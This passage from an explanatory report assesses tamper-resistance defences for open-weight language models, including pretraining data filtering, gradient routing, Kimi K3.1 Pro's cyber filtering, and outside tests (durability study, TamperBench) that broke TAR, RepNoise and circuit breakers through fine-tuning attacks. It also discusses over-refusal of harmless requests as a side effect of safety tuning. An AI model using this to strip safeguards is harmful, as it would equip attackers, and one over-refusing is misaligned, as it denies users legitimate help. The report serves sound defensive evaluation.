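Here $x_t$ is a token, $x_{<t}$ is the text before it, and $m_t$ is 0 for medical tokens and 1 for all others. The stricter version also replaces each medical token with a blank marker, so the token never reaches the model. This makes some sentences harder to follow, but with the gentler version the model can still learn something about medical terms from the surrounding text.

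Token filtering needs a classifier that takes context into account, since a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security. Rathi and Radford trained one with 224 million weights. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect, was 0.89 on web text, compared with 0.94 for a classifier that judged whole documents. Even so, when the two methods suppressed medical knowledge equally, the models trained with token filtering predicted biology texts better.

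Rathi and Radford measure the loss of medical ability by how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered one. To match their largest model trained with the strict token filter, an unfiltered model would need about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. After training to answer questions, the filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, and one model's output described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

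The advantage was smaller when the researchers tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. Among the largest models, those trained with strict token filtering needed 13 times as much medical text to regain the knowledge as those treated with an unlearning method, which tries to suppress knowledge after pretraining. Models trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as much, a far smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues found in biology. The two studies used different subjects, filters and unlearning methods, so it isn't clear which difference matters most. Medicine is a broad subject, and fragments of it may survive in many ordinary documents.

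The slowdown grew as the models got larger, which suggests that filtering could work well in much bigger ones. But larger models also needed less fine-tuning, relative to their pretraining, to recover the lost ability, so the compute an attacker needs may grow more slowly than the developer's.

Filtered models can still learn to refuse. When Rathi and Radford trained models to decline medical questions and answer others, those with the strict token filter refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. The document-filtered model refused both kinds at similar rates. The researchers think the token-filtered models learned to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. This is easier than recognising toxicity, which often consists of familiar words in a harmful context. But filtered models were poor at telling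 one medical field from another, so a developer couldn't easily train them to refuse questions about only one.

### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Another approach lets the model read hazardous text but tries to store what it learns in a separate part of the network. Rathi and Radford describe this method, called gradient routing, as an attempt to divide up a model's capabilities from the start of training. In simplified form, each update to the weights $\theta$ is:

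$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta-\eta\;M(x)\odot\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(x)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry, and $M(x)$ is a list of ones and zeros that marks which weights the text $x$ may change. For text labelled hazardous, the list has ones only for a reserved set of weights, which the developer deletes before release. An attacker who downloads the model then gets only weights that the labelled text never changed.

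Labelling errors should matter less than they do in ordinary filtering. Once the reserved weights handle hazardous text well, the model may also use them for unlabelled hazardous text, and so store more of that knowledge in the weights the developer will delete. Rathi and Radford say this should work in principle. But the separation has to be fairly complete, because any hazardous knowledge stored in the other weights remains in the released model.

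A developer could also keep the complete model on its own servers for vetted biologists and release only the reduced one. Ordinary filtering would require a separate pretraining run for each model.

### Hacking skills and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Cybersecurity is hard to filter because so much of it is ordinary programming. A programmer repairing a flaw and an attacker exploiting it both need to understand how the code fails, and a public bug report may describe both the repair and the exploit. Removing every such document would make a model worse at writing secure software but leave its ability to read code, run tools and correct its own mistakes. Those general skills matter a great deal in hacking, and most of gpt-oss's failures in Wallace and colleagues' tests came from weaknesses in skills like these.

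Moonshot tried to separate hacking knowledge from general coding skills in Kimi K3.1 Pro, launched on 24 October 2026. The company said it had removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and from the environments in which the model practises tasks, while keeping the coding skills, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. On an in-house test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

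The filtering raised the share of problems the model failed from 9.5% to 19%, but it still solved about four in five. Moonshot also acknowledged that K3.1 Pro outperformed its predecessor. The new model's general improvements apparently outweighed the effect of the filtering.

K3.1 Pro is also a weaker test of filtering than *Deep Ignorance*, because Moonshot didn't train it from scratch. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reports that the company built it on Kimi K3 with a large amount of further reinforcement learning. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* says that Moonshot removed the hacking material from the reinforcement learning and from mid-training, a phase between pretraining and post-training. Whatever K3 had learned about hacking in its original pretraining was therefore probably still in the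 model, in which case the filtering only limited further practice.

Moonshot says it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a loose standard if the frontier includes closed models, because an open model could nearly match the best of them and still meet the standard. Defenders would then lose most of the head start they get from using closed models first.

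K3.1 Pro scored 74.7% on ExploitBench in a benchmark table published by IT之家, behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 100% but well ahead of the open-weight GLM-5.3 at 54.4%. This suggests that K3.1 Pro still trails the leading closed models at developing exploits, as Kimi K3 did when UK AISI and CAISI tested it.

On Moonshot's in-house test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 85.7%. The released K3.1 Pro did not beat that score, though the unfiltered version would have. If attackers can already download that DeepSeek model, the filtering kept K3.1 Pro from raising the best score available to them on this test. The table has no DeepSeek score for ExploitBench, so it can't show whether the same is true there.

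Maier (2026), in the launch commentary *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls Moonshot's account of the removal frank but notes that it comes from a launch post, not a technical report. Outsiders would have trouble checking the two main figures because Moonshot used its own test and released a different version from the one that scored 90.5%.

Moonshot published the weights in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). The licence lets users modify, fine-tune and redistribute the model, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 5.6 terabytes in full and about 1.4 even when heavily compressed. Few individuals could run it at home, let alone retrain it, but a company or government with a data centre could do both.

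No published study appears to measure how much retraining it would take to restore the lost 9.5 points. The amount may depend less on texts than it does in biology, because a model can practise hacking on deliberately vulnerable software and learn from whether each attempt succeeds. An attacker could therefore generate much of the training material automatically. Wallace and colleagues gained very little from training gpt-oss this way, but gpt-oss was a weaker model in 2025, and nobody had deliberately withheld hacking practice from it.

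## Whether the defences survive independent tests

Most of the evidence for these defences comes from the people who designed them. Outside researchers who repeat the tests, or run harder ones, usually find much weaker protection than the original papers suggest.

### How a defence can look too strong

Fine-tuning a model involves choosing the data, the learning rate, the length of training and much else. If a defence's designers try ten combinations and all ten attacks fail, they have shown that the defence resists those ten, but an attacker can try others.

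Researchers in image recognition faced this problem years ago. Tiny changes to a picture can make a classifier mistake one object for another, and many papers claimed to prevent this. As *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) recounts, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 that a whole family of these defences appeared to work only because of faulty evaluation. Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues argued that testers must adapt each attack to the defence being tested. *0%, 45%, or 99%* describes another error, one that stronger attacks would not expose. With the same attack, prompts, guardrail and judge, the guardrail's benefit was statistically significant in three of four comparisons or in none, depending only on which text the guardrail could read during scoring.

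Narrow benchmarks can also make a defence look stronger than it is. A model may fail a multiple-choice exam but still be able to explain the answers in prose. Results are also hard to compare when papers use different benchmarks. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) looked at how the designers of TAR, Vaccine, circuit breakers and latent adversarial training had evaluated their methods. Of six common tests of safety and ability, none appeared in more than one of the four papers.

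Careless testing can also make a defence look weaker than it is, if the tester counts an attack as successful when the model refuses nothing but is too damaged to give useful answers.

### The durability study

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-examined RepNoise, which scrambles a model's representations of harmful text, and TAR, which simulates attacks during training. They mostly used the kinds of attack that each defence's designers had claimed it could resist. The Llama 2 and Llama 3 models they tested are now old, but the testing mistakes they identified are still easy to make.

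The original test of RepNoise presented the harmful examples in the same order every time, so repeating it always gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran the attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most harmful run produced a model almost as harmful as one with no defence.

They then repeated three of the original attacks on TAR, again five times each. The original paper had reported that two of these attacks recovered no hazardous biology knowledge and that the third raised the model's WMDP score to about 45%, where guessing gives 25%. In the new runs, each attack's best result was above 60%, close to the score of the undefended model. The original figures fell within the range of the new ones, so the paper had accurately reported runs that happened to go badly for the attacker. If an attack succeeds in 40% of runs, running it five times instead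 of once cuts the chance of missing the weakness from 60% to about 8%.

Small changes to the training software or settings made the attacks more reliable. When TAR did resist an attack, training tended to become unstable in the first few steps. Qi and colleagues suspected that the defence depended on this instability, and an attack designed to avoid it recovered most of the knowledge.

The format of the questions also affected the scores. An early TAR model scored at chance when the testers looked only at which answer letter it favoured. When they put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers, it scored over 45%. An updated version no longer had this weakness but was too sensitive to harmless biology questions.

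Both defences were meant to remove harmful information from the model, but the study gives good reason to doubt that they did. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples was enough to make the RepNoise model answer many harmful questions again. The TAR model regained much of its hazardous knowledge after training on texts outside the material its designers meant to remove. Training can't restore a fact that is in neither the new data nor the model, so the information was probably still in the model. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did not regain knowledge this way, which fits the idea that they never had it.

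Qi and colleagues also objected to how the TAR paper summarised its results. The version they examined averaged over 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations on one method with one dataset. Only two used the lightweight kind of fine-tuning that largely broke the defence. Suppose 26 attacks leave a model at 25% and two restore it to 70%. The average is:

$$\frac{26\times 25+2\times 70}{28}\approx 28.2\%$$

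This looks only slightly worse than guessing, although an attacker who used either of the two successful methods would have recovered everything.

The designers of both defences responded, at least in private. Qi and colleagues contacted them to check that the tests were faithful, thanked several of them for comments, and used the updated TAR model at its designers' request. The TAR paper's claims became more modest. According to Qi and colleagues, the 2024 version claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. In the abstract of the 2025 version, Tamirisa and colleagues claim resistance to hundreds of steps and do not explain the change.

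### A larger search for attacks that work

TamperBench applies the lessons of this study on a much larger scale. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families, each with up to 8 billion weights. Five were versions of the same Llama 3 chat model with different defences. The researchers downloaded these five from the defences' designers.

The researchers tampered with each model in nine ways. Two were fine-tuning on harmless data, as a company might do without intending to tamper, six were fine-tuning on harmful data, and one disturbed the model's internal representations while it ran. For the eight kinds of fine-tuning, an automated search tried 40 combinations of settings on every model, or about 6,700 trials in all. Disturbing the representations took seven or eight times as much computation per run, so the researchers used fixed settings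 and may have underestimated its effect.

From each set of 40 trials, they discarded any in which the model's MMLU-Pro score fell by more than 10% of its original value, then kept the remaining trial with the highest StrongREJECT score. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, the original model scores 45.0% on MMLU-Pro, so a tampered version must score at least 40.5%.

| Trial | StrongREJECT score | MMLU-Pro | Relative change | Result |
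|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.58 | 44.1% | −2% | Allowed |
| B | 0.81 | 41.4% | −8% | Allowed, and selected |
| C | 0.87 | 36.0% | −20% | Discarded |
| D | 0.92 | 18.0% | −60% | Discarded |

Without the limit, the researchers would report 0.92 for a model that had lost most of its ability. Qwen3-8B had a similar loss when the search aimed only at harmfulness, with its MMLU-Pro score falling from 59% to 18%. With a limit of 20%, they would choose trial C. The results depend somewhat on the limit, since harmfulness rose for several models when the researchers relaxed it to 20%.

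The limit is also inexact because the researchers used only 560 of the MMLU-Pro questions to save computation. A different selection could easily move a score of 45% by two points, so a trial near the limit might pass with one set and fail with another.

All 21 models had a worst-case StrongREJECT score above 0.74. Among the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights, worst-case scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. These models' average scores across the malicious kinds of tampering were at least 0.82, so they were vulnerable to more than one kind of attack.

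The five published defences made little difference. CRL, which extends the circuit-breaker method, had a worst case of 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the undefended Llama model. TAR lowered the worst case by 0.12. After malicious tampering, the TAR model still refused 38% of harmful requests on average, while the undefended one refused 10%. But the 10% limit is relative to each model's starting score, and the TAR model started at only 18% on MMLU-Pro, so an attacker could meet the limit with a model that was barely useful.

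How effective TAR appears depends on the judge. Hossain and colleagues rescored the answers with a smaller judge model, trained to reproduce the original judge's scores. On the smaller judge's scale, the TAR model averaged 0.41 after malicious tampering and the undefended model averaged 0.76. TAR therefore seems to preserve some refusals, although its low general capability may also reduce the quality of its harmful answers.

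TamperBench measures refusals, and TAR's designers had already found that TAR did little to protect them. The durability study tested the stronger claim that TAR suppresses hazardous knowledge.

Two of the testers had helped to design CRL, and another had worked on latent adversarial training, so the tests were not fully independent. This is less worrying because those defences did not do well.

### Larger models and retrained defences

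Hossain and colleagues ran a smaller set of tests on two bigger models, with 30 trials for each kind of tampering. After one kind of harmful fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B reached a StrongREJECT score of 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the 8-billion-weight version, and Llama 3 70B reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the smaller Llama. After another kind, tried only on Qwen3, the two sizes scored almost the same. Size gave no protection in these tests, and the larger models' higher scores may reflect better answers. But the tests covered only two kinds of tampering, and the largest open-weight models are more than ten times bigger than these.

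A low score is weak evidence of safety, as the smallest models show. After malicious tampering, the base version of Qwen3-0.6B averaged 0.76 and that of Qwen3-8B averaged 0.84, but the two refused about equally often. The smaller model scored lower because its harmful answers were vaguer and less convincing.

Ordinary post-training had opposite effects in two model families. After malicious tampering, the post-trained Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76, while its base model averaged 0.84. The post-trained model refused slightly more often, and its harmful answers were of slightly lower quality. In Llama 3, the post-trained models usually scored higher than their base models, clearly at 1 billion weights and slightly at 3 and 8 billion. At 8 billion, both versions refused 10% of the time, but the post-trained one gave somewhat more specific and convincing answers. Learning to follow instructions had apparently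 made it better at following harmful ones too. Alibaba has not published full details of how it trained Qwen3 for safety, so other developers can't tell what, if anything, to copy.

The researchers also rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models, mainly with the settings from the original papers. Booster, CRL and two others left average harmfulness after malicious tampering within 0.04 of the undefended score on two of the models. TAR reduced average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the others. CTRL, which rewrites training data, and T-Vaccine badly damaged the two Llama models, but the average harmfulness score was still at least 0.70.

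Some of these failures may come from how the researchers rebuilt the defences. They confirmed that their version of Booster worked against a simple attack on Llama 2, but they found no benefit from RSN-Tune, even using its designers' own code. They also had to shorten CTRL's training because the full schedule ruined the model. The results for Booster and CRL are therefore stronger evidence against the defences themselves than the results for RSN-Tune and CTRL.

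Several of the defences, including Booster, also faced attacks they were not designed to stop. Hossain and colleagues therefore tuned Booster and a version of TAR to resist a shorter attack with mostly harmless data, then searched again for attacks that would break them. Booster reduced the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on a Llama base model. Under the full-strength attack, the harmfulness score was still at least 0.82 for every version of both defences.

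### Thousands claimed, hundreds confirmed

Casper and colleagues describe the same pattern across the field. Papers on new defences often report that a model resists fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but as far as Casper and colleagues know, outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred fine-tuning steps at most.

Examples and steps are different units, so the gap may be smaller than these figures suggest. In each step, the algorithm processes a batch of examples and then adjusts the weights once:

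$$\text{steps}=\frac{\text{number of examples}\times\text{passes through the data}}{\text{examples per step}}$$

With 20 examples per step, one pass through 10,000 examples takes 500 steps, so a designer who claimed resistance to 10,000 examples and a tester who confirmed resistance to 500 steps could be describing the same result. But the difference in units can't explain every disagreement. The early TAR paper made its claim in steps, and outside tests broke the defence with far fewer than 5,000 steps.

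The figure of 10,000 steps that O'Brien and colleagues reported for filtered training data also comes from the developers' own tests. TamperBench could be used on filtered models, but Hossain and colleagues used it only on defences that try to preserve refusals.

Even a confirmed figure in the thousands might mean little in practice because, as Casper and colleagues point out, thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The 17-hour attacks in *Deep Ignorance* would have cost only $68 each at a rental price of $2 per chip per hour. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether finding suitable training data would be a greater obstacle.

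### What a worst-case score leaves out

A worst-case score shows how harmful a model can become, but is a poor guide to how hard it is to make the model that harmful. Suppose that 20 of 40 combinations of settings break an undefended model, and only one of the 40 breaks it after a defence is added. The worst-case score may be the same in both cases, but someone choosing settings at random would need two attempts on average to break the undefended model and 40 to break the defended one. At $30 an attempt, the expected cost rises from $60 to $1,200.

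This would stop some people from doing the work themselves, but not from downloading a copy that somebody else had altered, so the worst case is probably the better guide to the danger from a popular open-weight model. The average matters more for a model that few people want, because nobody may be willing to make 40 attempts.

TamperBench averages its scores over kinds of tampering, but the score for nearly every kind is already the best of 40 trials, so the averages don't measure this difficulty directly. Publishing the share of trials that succeeded would be more informative.

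Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, follow a model throughout an attack instead of measuring it only at the end. They multiply its safety by its general capability every 100 steps and add up the results. Dividing by the length of the attack, $T$, gives an average:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \text{safety}(t)\times\text{capability}(t)\,dt$$

Two hypothetical models keep a capability score of 0.6 throughout a 500-step attack. Their safety scores both fall from 0.7 to 0.3, the first model's at step 50 and the second's at step 400. The product of safety and capability is 0.18 for both at the end of the attack. The average of that product over all 500 steps is 0.20 for the first model and 0.37 for the second, which shows that the second resisted for much longer.

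In Dahlgren and Muhamed's tests, a Llama model with latent adversarial training scored 0.321 and an undefended one scored 0.316. This difference of 0.005 is no evidence that the defence works, because they used only 100 questions per benchmark and the undefended model was a slightly newer version of Llama. The model with circuit breakers scored 0.297. TAR came last of 11 models, at 0.145 in their table and 0.161 in their text.

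The TAR result also shows that a high safety score can be misleading. Dahlgren and Muhamed define safety as the share of hazardous-biology questions that a model gets wrong, and TAR's score averaged 0.917. It therefore answered only about 8% of the questions correctly, when guessing would give 25%. A model that lacks the knowledge should do no worse than guessing, so TAR was probably failing to give valid answers. Hossain and colleagues saw a similar problem on MMLU-Pro, where their TAR model gave no answer letter 22% of the time.

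Worst-case scores also don't measure how harmful a model becomes by accident. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the CRL model's average harmfulness was 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. This modest benefit could matter to the company in Qi's earlier example that adapts a chatbot for schoolchildren. Such a company isn't searching through 40 combinations for the most harmful one, so testers should also try each defence on the kinds of harmless data that companies use.

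### What a fair test needs

Safes can be certified for limited protection. The TL-15 rating, which Qi and colleagues cite, means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A defence for open-weight models could come with a similar statement of the kinds of tampering covered, the attacker's data and computing budget, and the loss of general capability that counts as failure.

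Testers would then have to try hard to break the defence within those limits. Qi and colleagues recommend attacks designed for each defence, repeated runs with different random choices, and several measures of both safety and usefulness. The results should include the worst case as well as the average. TamperBench meets many of these conditions, but it runs the same search on every model instead of using an attack designed for each defence, so its scores could still be too favourable to the defences.

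Testing defences only against fine-tuning is too narrow. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model themselves may not need to change its weights, because they can manipulate prompts or internal representations with far fewer resources. Casper and colleagues add that researchers have not yet tested defences against deliberate attacks that use merging, compression and several other kinds of change. Testing every combination would take too many resources, and nobody yet knows which ones testers could safely skip.

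Most developers of leading open-weight models don't report tampering tests. When Casper and colleagues published their review in March 2026, gpt-oss was the only such model they knew of whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release. Buyers therefore have little evidence of how well a model's safeguards withstand tampering. In the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, Hossain says that governments need more rigorous evidence when they assess and buy models for healthcare, education and other public services. A hospital could start by asking the supplier for the results of safety tests run after fine-tuning.

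## What the defences cost in general capability

Keeping hazardous knowledge out of an open-weight model is so far the only way to protect it without measurably harming its general ability, and the good evidence that this works comes from small models. Filtering biology texts out of the training data barely changed those models' scores on general tests. Most attempts to make refusals permanent also left the model's abilities largely intact, but they did little to stop tampering. TAR, the exception, gave some protection but removed a large part of the model's general ability.

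A defended model may score lower on ordinary tests, refuse harmless requests, become hard to fine-tune for new tasks, or lack knowledge that doctors, biologists or security staff need. Test scores can fail to reflect most of these problems. For example, SpecDef leaves a model's answers almost unchanged, so it should barely affect test scores, but it obstructs fine-tuning for every purpose, harmless or not.

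### Scores on ordinary tests

Most of the figures come from three tests. MMLU is an exam in 57 subjects with four options per question, MMLU-Pro is its harder successor, and MT-Bench rates the quality of a conversation out of 10. *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025), which introduces SEAM, uses other tests. It claims that SEAM preserves a model's usefulness on harmless tasks. One of its experiments gives a rough idea of the capability lost, although it measured the defended model after a weak attack.

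| Defence | Model | Benchmark | Before → after | Change | Source | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR (biology) | Llama 3 8B | MMLU, unrelated subjects | 67.3% → 54.7% | −12.6 points | TAR's designers | A |
| TAR (chemistry) | Llama 3 8B | MMLU, unrelated subjects | 68.2% → 56.5% | −11.7 points | TAR's designers | A |
| TAR (cybersecurity) | Llama 3 8B | MMLU, unrelated subjects | 68.2% → 60.7% | −7.5 points | TAR's designers | A |
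| TAR (refusals) | Llama 3 8B | MT-Bench | 8.1 → 6.3 | −1.8 | TAR's designers | B |
| Circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B | MT-Bench | 8.1 → 8.0 | −0.1 | TAR's designers | B |
| TAR (downloaded version) | Llama 3 8B | MMLU-Pro | about 45% → 18% | about −27 points | Hossain and colleagues | C |
| Circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B | MMLU-Pro | about 45% → at least 40% | at most about −5 points | Hossain and colleagues | C |
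| Latent adversarial training | Llama 3 8B | MMLU-Pro | about 45% → at least 40% | at most about −5 points | Hossain and colleagues | C |
| SEAM | Llama 2 7B | Average of four tests | about 52% → 49.7% | about −2 points | *Self-Destructive Language Model* | None |
| Strong data filter | 6.9B, trained from scratch | Average of four other tests | 56.1% → 55.5% | −0.5 points | O'Brien and colleagues | D |
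| Weak data filter | 6.9B, trained from scratch | Average of four other tests | 56.1% → 57.9% | +1.8 points | O'Brien and colleagues | D |

Only figures with the same group letter can be compared. The SEAM figure cannot be compared with any other because it includes the effect of an attack.

TAR's loss looks much larger on the harder exam. Part of the reason is that the TAR model often wrote out an answer without giving its letter, which the automatic marking counted as wrong. When Hossain and colleagues had a judge model accept such answers, the score rose from 18% to 24%. The two exams also reward guessing differently, so it helps to calculate how much of the score above guessing has disappeared:

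$$\text{share lost}=\frac{\text{before}-\text{after}}{\text{before}-\text{guessing}}$$

Guessing earns 25% on MMLU and roughly 10% on MMLU-Pro. Counting only points above the guessing score, the biology version of TAR lost 12.6 of 42.3 points on MMLU, or about 30%. On MMLU-Pro, even with the generous marking, the downloaded version lost 21 of 35 points, or 60%. Some of that loss may be intentional, since MMLU-Pro includes biology and health questions, while the MMLU figures leave out the subjects closest to the hazard. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that MMLU, the easier exam, understates the damage.

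Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training reduce general capability far less, though the shortened MMLU-Pro that Hossain and colleagues used can't measure a loss of a few points precisely. O'Brien and colleagues also found only minor effects on general ability when they applied circuit breakers to their own models, with or without latent adversarial training.

Some of the worst figures may be due to how testers applied a defence rather than to the defence itself. When Hossain and colleagues rebuilt CTRL and T-Vaccine, two Llama models fell from around 40% on MMLU-Pro to between 7% and 9%, which is below the score expected from guessing. The CTRL models repeated an answer from one of the worked examples in the prompt. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same mix of data, without CTRL's preparation, did just as much damage, so the method was probably not the cause.

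Searching for better settings also reduced the capability loss in five of six cases. With the new settings, Booster lowered a Llama chat model's MMLU-Pro score by 8 points instead of 14, and a version of TAR lowered a base model's score by 7 instead of 13. None of the tuned versions withstood the full-strength attack.

A large drop in a model's MMLU-Pro score is a fair sign of large losses in other abilities. In tests of tampered models, when the MMLU-Pro score fell by at least a tenth, scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and coding also fell by at least a tenth in 79% to 89% of cases, depending on the test. The relationship may be different for models that a defence has damaged.

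### What filtering did to unrelated abilities

O'Brien and colleagues report no apparent overall loss of ability outside biology. The weak filter seems to have improved the model, but almost all of the gain comes from LAMBADA, a test in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, where the score rose from 47.1% to 54.1%. Elsewhere in the paper they report 51.9% for the unfiltered model, so much of the rise may be noise.

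On the three tests other than LAMBADA, the unfiltered model averages 59.0%, the model with the weak filter 59.2% and the model with the strong filter 58.3%. The strong filter's small loss comes mainly from MMLU, where the score fell from 44.9% to 43.2%. That version of MMLU includes biology and medicine, so some of the drop could be in subjects close to those the researchers wanted to suppress.

The filtered model's result is much better than TAR's. It is also easier to believe than a claim that a training method removed knowledge cleanly, because the filtered model never had to unlearn anything.

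### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refuses to tell a pharmacist which common medicines are dangerous together has failed at ordinary work, even if it would answer every question in a knowledge test. These tests mostly miss such failures because they contain few questions that sound harmful. When a model does refuse a test question, the scoring counts the refusal as a wrong answer like any other.

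There is little evidence that tamper-resistance methods cause over-refusal. Hossain and colleagues found that their T-Vaccine model scored 7% on exam questions given without worked examples, refusing too many and getting many of the others wrong. The updated TAR model that Qi and colleagues examined was too sensitive to harmless biology questions. Both observations come from small models, and neither shows how often a user would meet an unnecessary refusal.

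Over-refusal is better known as a side effect of ordinary safety tuning. So is the "safety tax", the reasoning ability that a model loses when its developer first trains it to reason through problems at length and then adds safety tuning. Because a safety-tuned model already has both problems before anyone adds TAR or circuit breakers, the effect of tamper resistance on capability has to be measured by comparing that model with and without the defence.

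A defence could still add to the safety tax. The models in the table answer without reasoning at length first, so their scores can't show whether a defence would disrupt a chain of reasoning thousands of words long.

### Learning new tasks

Many people choose an open-weight model because they can adapt it. SpecDef prevents this for users who don't know how to undo the defence. It also makes the model slightly larger, because it adds a compensating layer for every layer it changes. TAR preserved more of this adaptability, since its biology version could still learn economics.

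Filtering seems to leave a model able to learn subjects other than the filtered one. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned an unfiltered and a filtered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, with similar results. LAMBADA scores rose by 9.7 points for the unfiltered model and 7.6 for the filtered one, while MMLU scores fell by 2.1 and 3.2 points respectively. They did this to check that the filtered model wasn't failing the biology test merely because it was unused to the format, but the results also suggest that it learns normally.

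Filtering a subject out of the training data hinders legitimate users who need that subject as much as it hinders attackers. Training works the same way whatever the trainer's motive, so a vaccine company that wants to teach the model virology would restore the missing knowledge as slowly as an attacker would. The company would probably have better texts and experts to help, but a small university laboratory might not.

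T-Vaccine shows why a developer should test a model both before and after fine-tuning. Its designers measured usefulness by how well models performed after customers had fine-tuned them. A model could pass that test and still be nearly useless to someone who downloads it and uses it without fine-tuning, as Hossain and colleagues found with their version.

SEAM trains a model to perform worse on a set of harmless data if it is fine-tuned for harm, so the defence depends on which harmless data the developer chooses. *Self-Destructive Language Model* uses one general set of instructions and leaves open which set would work best. A model intended for hospitals or law firms would need its own tests.

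### Knowledge that professionals need

The strong filter discarded roughly 35 million of the 410 million documents in the first phase of training. On a test set in which more than a third of the documents were hazardous, its blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Hazardous documents are far rarer in ordinary web text, so a much larger share of the text discarded there would be harmless.

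Adding a classifier did not prevent some odd mistakes. Even the weak filter removed a news report on oil prices during the Covid pandemic, an encyclopaedia entry on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about how to make a program harder to reverse-engineer. Those losses hardly matter, but O'Brien and colleagues also list a study of patients with hepatitis B, a review of possible causes of Crohn's disease and an article on combining antibiotics. Most of the documents discarded from the last phase of training were scientific papers or web pages, and the papers were commonly about medicine, public health and viruses.

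One of the main tests of general knowledge covered 53 MMLU subjects outside biology, and another covered school and college biology. Both left out virology and medical genetics because these overlap with the hazardous material. Leaving them out was sensible for checking whether the filter damaged unrelated abilities, but an infectious-disease doctor can learn very little from the results about what the model has lost.

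Filtered models can still use documents in the prompt, so a hospital could make up for part of the loss by connecting the model to its own medical library. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a closed developer could give only trusted users access to such a library. With open weights, anyone can supply the documents, so the model's ability to use them also weakens the defence.

The problem is harder in cybersecurity. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can limit harmful abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, such as offensive hacking and defensive security. The filtering that lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking score took some help away from attackers, but also from security testers who look for software flaws to repair them.

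### From seven billion weights to a trillion

All the figures in the table come from models with about 7 or 8 billion weights, and the largest open-weight models have more than a hundred times as many. Hossain and colleagues tested models with 32 and 70 billion weights, but without any added defences, so those tests don't measure how much defences reduce general capability.

A defence that barely weakens a small model could weaken a frontier model more. The unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* scored 45% on MMLU, only 20 points above guessing, so it had little knowledge to lose. A frontier model might have used the papers that the filter removed to answer questions that the small model could not answer even with them. Small losses could also compound over long tasks. If a defence lowered a model's reliability from 99% to 98% per step, its exam scores would barely change, but its chance of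 completing 50 steps without an error would fall from about 61% to 36%.

Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering. If they do, developers will have to discard more harmless text as models grow. Casper and colleagues also ask whether filtering one subject can have large unintended effects on others. Nobody can yet predict these effects from the training data.

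O'Brien and colleagues think better classifiers are an achievable engineering goal, and a large developer can afford them. With a less cautious threshold, their own classifier removed only 0.94% of the documents in the first phase, about a ninth of what the blocklist alone removed, but this setting also lets more hazardous text through.

The direct way to find out whether filtering reduces a frontier model's general capability is to train two such models that differ only in whether their pretraining data was filtered. The pretraining runs for *Deep Ignorance* were done under a computing contract worth $476,000. A second frontier model, trained only for comparison, could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and a company that has already paid for the first has little commercial reason to train it. Moonshot's claim that Kimi K3.1 Pro kept its coding skills is no substitute for such a comparison.

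### Resistance against capability

We can picture each defence as a point on a chart, with resistance to tampering on the horizontal axis and general capability on the vertical one. An undefended model sits high on the left. A model with random weights would be at the bottom right, since it is no help to anybody and an attacker would have to train it from the beginning. If $R$ is resistance and $C$ is capability, defence A beats defence B when:

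$$R_A> R_B\quad\text{and}\quad C_A> C_B$$

A defence is worth having only if no other beats it on both resistance to tampering and general capability. Hossain and colleagues report both for five defences on the same Llama 3 model, if we take resistance to be the share of harmful requests that a model still refuses after malicious tampering. The undefended model refuses 10% and scores 45% on general capability. Circuit breakers, latent adversarial training and two similar methods give similar results, with refusal rates of 9% to 13% and capability scores of at least 40%. TAR refuses 38% but scores 18% on capability, or 24% with the generous marking. None of the five defences combines high resistance with high capability.

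Few people would want the TAR model, which has lost more than half of its MMLU-Pro score above guessing and still answers about six in ten harmful requests. Nothing on this chart beats it on both measures, but that is a weak test, because the random model also passes it.

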